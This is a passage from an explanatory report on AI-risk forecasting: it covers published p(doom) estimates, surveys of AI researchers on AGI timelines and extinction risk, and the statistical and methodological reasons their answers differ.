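Carlsmith's figure was therefore about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Because of the first condition, the figure includes his doubt about whether such AI will exist by 2070. If we assume it will, the estimates behind the 5% figure give about 8%. The gap between these two figures would be much larger for somebody who thought AGI unlikely before 2070, so two people can agree on how dangerous AGI would be and still state very different probabilities.

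| Person | Date | Value | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | next 100 years |
| Joe Carlsmith | 2021 | 5% | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly damages its future | within 10 years of powerful AI |
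| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | next 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |

Christiano, a leading safety researcher, gave both of his figures in the same post. The second is more than twice the first because it also covers outcomes in which humanity ruins its future without most people dying. Unlike Ord's and Carlsmith's figures, both are conditional on somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Amodei's description of the event is too vague to tell whether it includes extinction.

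Some people also adjust their estimates towards those of others. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that he personally put the risk above 50% but gave a lower figure because other experts disagreed with him.

The best comparison comes from the reviewers Carlsmith invited to assess his report, who all used the same definition of the risk and the same deadline. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI put the risk at 0.4%, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%, and Soares at more than 77%, so their estimates reflect a real disagreement. Because Carlsmith chose the reviewers, their answers cannot show which view is most common in the community.

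It is also impossible to tell from a person's p(doom) alone what they want to do. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk is 25% if her company builds AGI and 30% if it leaves the work to less careful rivals. She has a reason to build. If she also thought a treaty could bring the risk down to 5%, she would have a much stronger reason to campaign for one, though her p(doom) might still be 25%.

### Joining and leaving

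Newcomers once arrived through mailing lists and blogs. Many now take a course, such as one from BlueDot Impact, which has trained people in AI safety since 2022. Some then apply for a fellowship, which usually means a few months of research under a mentor. By November 2026 BlueDot had also made 1,276 grants, totalling $9.15 million, to people starting projects or changing careers in AI safety and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving encourages staff at the leading AI companies to leave and start safety organisations.

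Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If that held for every programme, fellowships would add at least 1,600 people in one year, more than the whole field employed in 2025. The share across all programmes is probably lower, partly because some people complete several fellowships and many programmes are less selective than MATS. Organisations also lack senior researchers to supervise beginners, so many fellows who want to stay in the field may not find a job.

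No one knows how many people leave the community, and surveys of volunteers are little help. LessWrong's unofficial survey at the end of 2024 drew 279 responses, compared with 558 a year earlier and about 1,200 in 2012. Changes in how widely people shared the survey could explain much of the fall, and many people who work on AI safety do not use the forum.

People who publish why they changed their minds often reject a basic assumption about intelligence. One former believer, who had regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, came to agree with the physicist David Deutsch that a true AGI would have to create new explanations, as people do, and that larger language models will not achieve this. The writer also argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it. But if we cannot predict discoveries, we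 also cannot be confident that the one needed for AGI is far away.

Others still expect AGI but no longer fear it. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research institute that safety donors had supported, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Many in the community saw this as a betrayal, because the founders were using donor-funded expertise to speed up AI.

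Many well-known resignations, by contrast, came from people who still worried about the danger of AGI. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and Coxon gave his warning as he left Anthropic. Both companies claimed to be building AGI carefully, and the two men continued to warn about the danger after leaving.

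## When do AI researchers and forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts since late 2024 put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to the end of the century. The AI Futures Project, a small research group directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI systems to replace human AI researchers in 2027. In the longest-running series of surveys, AI researchers gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from differences in the milestones, the conditions attached to them, and the people who answered.

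### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people on when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040, and the group medians ranged from 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, and that people who work on AGI may be inclined to expect it early.

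AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, later surveyed far more researchers. It asked them to forecast high-level machine intelligence, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fuller definition, reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the forecasts are about when such machines could exist. Employers might take much longer to use them.

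*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on a 2016 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked nearly the same questions of researchers who had published at the same two conferences. About 17% of them (738 people) replied. AI Impacts calculated a combined forecast of 36.6 years, or 2059, which differed by only two years from the date forecast six years earlier.

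The date moved much further in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives 2047 as the 50% year. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that this is 13 years earlier than the 2022 result, which the newer analysis puts at 2060. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may have changed many minds. But AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

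The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 answers (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The 50% year moved from 2047 in the previous survey to 2042. This is better evidence of a change in opinion than the larger jump before it, because the last two surveys drew on the same venues.

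Over the whole series, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. It would have fallen by about eight years even if nobody had changed their mind, because eight years had passed.

The falling response rate is a weakness, because people who answer may differ from people who don't. In 2023 the organisers checked for this and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but they could not compare respondents' opinions with those of people who never answered. Portfolio also reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were also collected before the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

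The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller survey more recently, questioning 103 published AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. With so few respondents, the survey is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

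### Turning many answers into one year

AI Impacts gets its 50% years by combining researchers' forecasts, not by taking the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) explains the method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fit a curve to them. In the main analysis, they average the curves' probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

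Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 60%, 60% and 0%. Two of the three think it more likely than not, but the average is 40%, so the combined forecast doesn't reach 50% until after 2040. A minority who think the milestone is very distant can therefore make the combined date considerably later.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the probability will reach a given level, and others for the probability by a given year. In earlier surveys, people asked about fixed years tended to give later forecasts. Individual answers also vary enormously. *2022 AI expert survey results* plots individual respondents' curves, and almost every combination of date and probability has a respondent who roughly agrees with it.

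### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to the latest survey gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than the corresponding date for all tasks.

This order makes little sense because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The chance that all occupations are automatable by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance for all tasks. The surveys have found the opposite every time. In 2016 the combined forecasts were 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations, and in 2023 they were 2047 and 2116.

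Nobody has fully explained the gap. Different respondents answer the two questions, so few people contradict themselves openly. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. This may make them think about the hardest cases, while "every task" remains abstract. A job title may also bring to mind responsibility and trust, which a list of tasks leaves out. According to Portfolio, the survey researchers think the different definitions and wording account for part of the gap, but they are not sure why it is so large.

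The gap has narrowed from about a century in 2022, but it is still almost three times the 19 years by which the forecast for tasks moved between 2016 and 2024. Citing only one of the two dates can mislead readers about how soon researchers expect AGI.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

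Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

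Because of the condition, 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI more likely than not. It leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel never agrees before 2100. Putting the two answers together gives

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' median (50%, in 2050) and their upper quartile (75%, in 2065), so the unconditional median is around 2057. This figure is approximate because combining the median answers to two questions may not reproduce any single expert's view.

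The forecasters also had to predict their colleagues' opinions. A panellist might expect AGI by 2035 but think that experts will argue for another decade about whether it qualifies, and would then have to forecast 2045.

A blogger called titotal noticed a related confusion in the panel's first report, which presented some predictions about the panel's future opinions as plain probabilities. Readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. The probability of rapid progress could be higher or lower than this predicted vote share.

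Members of the panel now expect AI to be somewhat more important than they did a year earlier. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated its likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone make forecasts and combines them into a running estimate. One of its questions is when a single "weakly general AI" system will pass four tests: a Turing test, a test of common-sense language understanding, a school mathematics exam, and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027. By late July 2026, when about 1,800 people had taken part, the median had moved 16 months later, to August 2028.

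That looks odd at a time when AI was advancing quickly. One possible reason is that the question requires a single system to pass rather dated tests, which companies have little incentive to run. A later date may reflect doubt that anyone will meet the question's exact terms.

A harder Metaculus question requires a system that can also pass a long adversarial Turing test, answer expert exam questions, write programs and control a robot that assembles a model car. In July 2026, the median prediction of about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. In 2023, Bailey quoted a Metaculus median of 2032, so this estimate has hardly changed in three years.

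### The AI Futures Project

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly leads to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for this intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the most likely single year. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If someone gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 45% to later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2028 because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Other AI 2027 authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

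In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier model. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

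They based this mainly on time horizons, which METR measures. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes four times out of five. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a required length is

wait = d × log₂(H / h)

where *d* is the doubling time, *H* the required horizon and *h* the current one. Kokotajlo lowered *H* from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him, and shortened *d* from 5.5 months to 4. In April 2026 the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year, his old values give a wait of about 66 months and the new ones about 42, so the date moves from late 2031 to late 2029. His actual median was earlier still, because the group's model also allows the growth to accelerate.

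In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how much the trend will accelerate. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work *u* times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is *u* − 1. If *u* is 1.5 and the gain doubles every six months, the gain would rise from 0.5 to 8 in two years, and engineers would then work nine times as fast. The new method still requires a guess about how large *u* must be before companies no longer need the engineers.

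The largest revision followed a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. They said they would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treated this as a speed-up of about 1.7 due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

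2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Everyone who wrote the update now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029.

But the evidence behind this revision is hard to check. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure and 2.4 for its high one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and that one sceptic complained the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed by the trend, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the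 chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had already described how fast they were progressing.

### Why the answers differ by decades

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company prefers to the best human ones | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
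| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "weakly general AI" that passes four tests | none | August 2028 |
| 103 published AI researchers, October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | none | 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | general AI that can also control a robot | none | October 2032 |
| Authors at six AI venues, December 2024 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply | no major disruption to science | 2042 |
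| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals in non-physical work, as judged by most of the panel | happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | the same | happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Authors at six AI venues, December 2024 | machines that can take over every occupation | no major disruption to science | 2098 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate one profession, which mostly works at a computer, while high-level machine intelligence must also be able to nurse patients and repair roofs. A person could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2042.

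Definitions do not fully explain why the forecasts differ. The expert panel leaves physical work out of its definition, which ought to bring the date forward, yet its experts gave a later year than the AI authors gave for AI that can do every task. The requirement that most panellists agree probably delays the date. The mix of professions on the panel may also delay it, since economists tend to be cautious about rapid change. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes another survey, in which 69 economists gave an average chance of 14% to "rapid" progress by 2030, where AI could complete years of research in days.

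People who build AI expect much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and more than half expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Employees see unreleased systems and use AI heavily, so they may know something outsiders don't. But they also chose to work at a company that expects powerful AI soon, and many of them own shares in it. Leaders of the AI-risk community fall in between. In February 2026, 59 of them estimated when there would be an even chance of AGI, and their median answer was 2033.

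The remaining gap exists mainly because forecasters disagree about whether automated AI research will set off an intelligence explosion. If it does, the later milestones in the table might follow the first within a few years. But if progress depends on computing power, slow experiments or experience of the physical world, a company could automate its researchers and still wait decades for machines that do every job.

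### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he argues that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting. An intelligent agent needs a model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. LeCun illustrates the point with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours and whose eyes send about two million bytes a second to the brain:

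16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which no person could read in a thousand lifetimes. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also develop human intelligence. Companies now also train models on images and video.

His other well-known argument is that errors accumulate. If each word has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has only a 37% chance of staying on course. The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that models increasingly do, at least in software, where failed tests expose many errors.

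LeCun objects more to the method than to the date. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade, and he has since started a company to build systems that model the physical world. Even a decade from 2024 would be earlier than the surveyed authors' forecast of 2042.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks work well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He expects them to remain unreliable until researchers combine them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

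In the Cybernews survey, as Playtech reports, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% said that AGI already exists or will exist within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened.

### How earlier forecasts fared

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025. It had not arrived by then, which is consistent with their forecast because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Narrower predictions are easier to judge, and experts have more often predicted dates that were too late than too early. In 2016, for example, they expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but language models could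 do so by 2023.

The largest apparent forecasting error is in mathematics. According to VentureBeat, the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) mentions the September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An announcement is not a verified result, and people still have to confirm that a Lean proof states the right theorem. If either proof holds up, the forecast for solving a famous open problem was wrong by about 24 years.

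Tournament forecasters made a similar mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts for the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave 2.3% on average and AI experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The expert panel's forecasts of time horizons looked outdated even sooner. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

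Experts who underestimate AI's test scores are not necessarily predicting AGI too late. Developers can train directly for well-defined tests, while most jobs involve vague goals and problems that nobody has written down. A forecaster could therefore predict every score correctly and still misjudge how much the scores matter for AGI.

AI 2027 made the opposite error at first. A self-assessment in early 2026 found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, though most of its qualitative predictions were on track. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their estimate relies on METR's figure for a single company, whereas the earlier assessment covered a range of published measures.

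## How many AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction?

Only a minority of AI researchers think AI will probably end humanity, but about half of survey respondents see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. In the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more, so at most about a quarter think such a catastrophe is more likely than not.

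### The questions and the answers

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, gives the wording of the extinction questions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. There are three versions, and each respondent receives one of them at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and concern something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ as follows:

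- In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances".
- In the loss-of-control version, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version is the general one with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

AI Impacts published the newest results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general version of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also gives a median of 10% for the combined answers. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

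| Survey | Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | all three combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |
| 2023 | general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2022 | general | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |

In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. IFLScience quotes the researchers as writing "greater than 10 percent", which cannot be literally true. The 51.4% must come from the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median as high as 10%. If 51.4% of respondents had answered more than 10%, that median would have been above 10%. IFLScience also calls the 5% medians "means", although the actual means are about three times as high.

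The 2016 survey, which had none of these three versions, asked respondents to divide their probability among possible effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. AI Impacts has kept this question, and the median for the worst outcome was again 5% in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% probability.

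### How one survey can produce different headlines

Suppose ten researchers give these answers, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 75

The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean is 16%, because the answers add up to 160, and two people account for almost three-quarters of that total. Nobody can answer less than zero, but a few people can raise the mean by answering 75% or 100%. Müller and Bostrom saw the same effect in the forecasts they collected of when machines would match people at most jobs. Nobody could choose a year before the survey, but some chose years in the very distant future, so the mean was 2081 and the median 2040.

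Four of the ten researchers also gave at least 10%. In a larger group, that share could be almost half while the median stayed at 5%. So "half of researchers see a 10% risk" and "the typical researcher sees a 5% risk" can both be fair summaries of the 2023 survey, as long as readers understand that the first means 10% or more.

If the two researchers who answered 5% changed their answers to 10%, the median would double to 10%, but the mean would rise only from 16% to 17%. Something similar probably happened between the last two surveys. On the general version, the median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but the doubled median exaggerates the change.

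### How the wording changes the answers

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could end humanity, so the loss-of-control version should produce lower estimates than the general one. In both 2022 and 2023 it produced higher ones. The gap between the 2023 means was 3.2 percentage points. The standard error, which indicates how large a gap chance alone would typically produce, is

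√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2

where 23 and 26 are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers, in percentage points. A gap of 3.2 is therefore unlikely to be an accident. Perhaps a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

As expected, the 100-year version also produced lower estimates than the general version. Its mean was nearly 90% of the general version's, which suggests that researchers who fear a catastrophe mostly expect it within a century.

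The form of the answer may matter far more. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues told respondents about some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". These respondents put the chance of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

Grace doubts that the surveyed researchers also meant tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and feels they must give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents wrote much larger numbers, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. Her reply makes it unlikely that the whole result is a misunderstanding, but does not show that people have a settled probability in mind before someone asks for one. Axios' *AI's extinction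 debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that even inside AI laboratories, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

It is also unclear how much of each estimate concerns extinction. A future in which everybody survives but machines permanently take all power from humanity would count as "severe disempowerment", so a researcher who answers 10% might put the chance of extinction at 9% or at 1%. Grace acknowledges that some respondents described disasters other than extinction in their comments, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

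### Would the people who did not answer agree?

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply, so their opinions could change the result a great deal. If a quarter of them would have given at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who answered, the share among everyone invited would be

0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 25% ≈ 28%

Grace offers several reasons to think the real difference is much smaller. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. She infers that few people would have declined to take part because they expected such questions.

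That inference is somewhat uncertain. AI Impacts pays respondents, typically $50, which gives irritated sceptics a reason to finish the survey but may not persuade them to start it. In 2024 it gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Two of the twelve who used it objected to what such surveys lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down, but twelve people are far too few to show how common that motive is.

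Grace has better evidence that AI safety enthusiasts do not account for the result. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. The median answer was still 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about AI.

Some groups replied less often than others, which could have made the overall estimate of the risk too high or too low. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the totals much. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, and those who did reply gave higher estimates of the risk.

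Groups that people join because they are interested in AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the 59 leaders of the AI-risk community who gave dates for AGI also estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard, who answered a question very close to the general version before the event began. The paper attributes the gap between the audience and AI researchers partly to who chose to attend, but the audience also answered more than two years later, and their question had an extra word, "unimpeded". AI Impacts avoids the most obvious form of this bias by sending its surveys to every author it can reach.

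### Does expertise in AI help?

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems learn and fail, but judging whether a failure could end humanity also requires knowledge of weapons, disease, politics and much else. Even within their own field their forecasts are inconsistent: their dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations" are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's capabilities. This could lead the surveys to overstate how powerful AI will be, but not necessarily how dangerous.

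Grace agrees that the estimates are unreliable. In 2023 they ranged from 0% to 100%, so most individual researchers must be badly wrong. She defends the surveys because they show that people were wrong to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess about the danger, and she prefers the guesses of thousands of informed people to the unstated guesses of a few. Her defense is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't show that the median estimate is accurate.

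Many researchers are unfamiliar with the main arguments that AI is dangerous. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the arguments that Bailey borrowed from Bostrom. The experts who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried. The experts split between those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

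*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes this to mean that differences in exposure to the arguments explain part of the disagreement. The causation could also run the other way. A researcher who already fears AI will read more about its dangers, and one who finds such fears silly has little reason to learn the terms used to discuss them. Field surveyed people only once, so the results cannot show which came first.

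### When both sides heard the arguments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion would bring people's views closer together. Superforecasters and specialists in several dangers, including AI, estimated the chances of various disasters and exchanged arguments in teams over several months. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations.

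At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's result as about 3%, omitting the superforecasters' estimate. Neither figure includes disempowerment, which AI Impacts' questions cover, so both should be lower than the answers to those questions.

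The months of discussion narrowed the gap very little, so unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot fully explain the disagreement. Superforecasters often start with the frequency of similar past events, and humanity has never died out. But survival is weak evidence of safety, as in Bailey's discussion of asteroids. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did when both groups predicted AI's results at the mathematics olympiad. That is a reason to doubt their judgement of how fast AI will improve, but less of a reason to doubt their judgement of whether people will be able to control it.

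### Other recent surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who gave anonymous estimates over three rounds and could revise them in light of one another's reasoning. According to IDM, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody but caused losses that large would qualify, so these percentages do not measure the risk of extinction.

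In Cybernews's October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech. But many of them did not expect an extremely bad outcome. Only 9.7% of respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, while 48.5% expected it to be fairly or very good.

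In the larger surveys too, many respondents are both hopeful and worried. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

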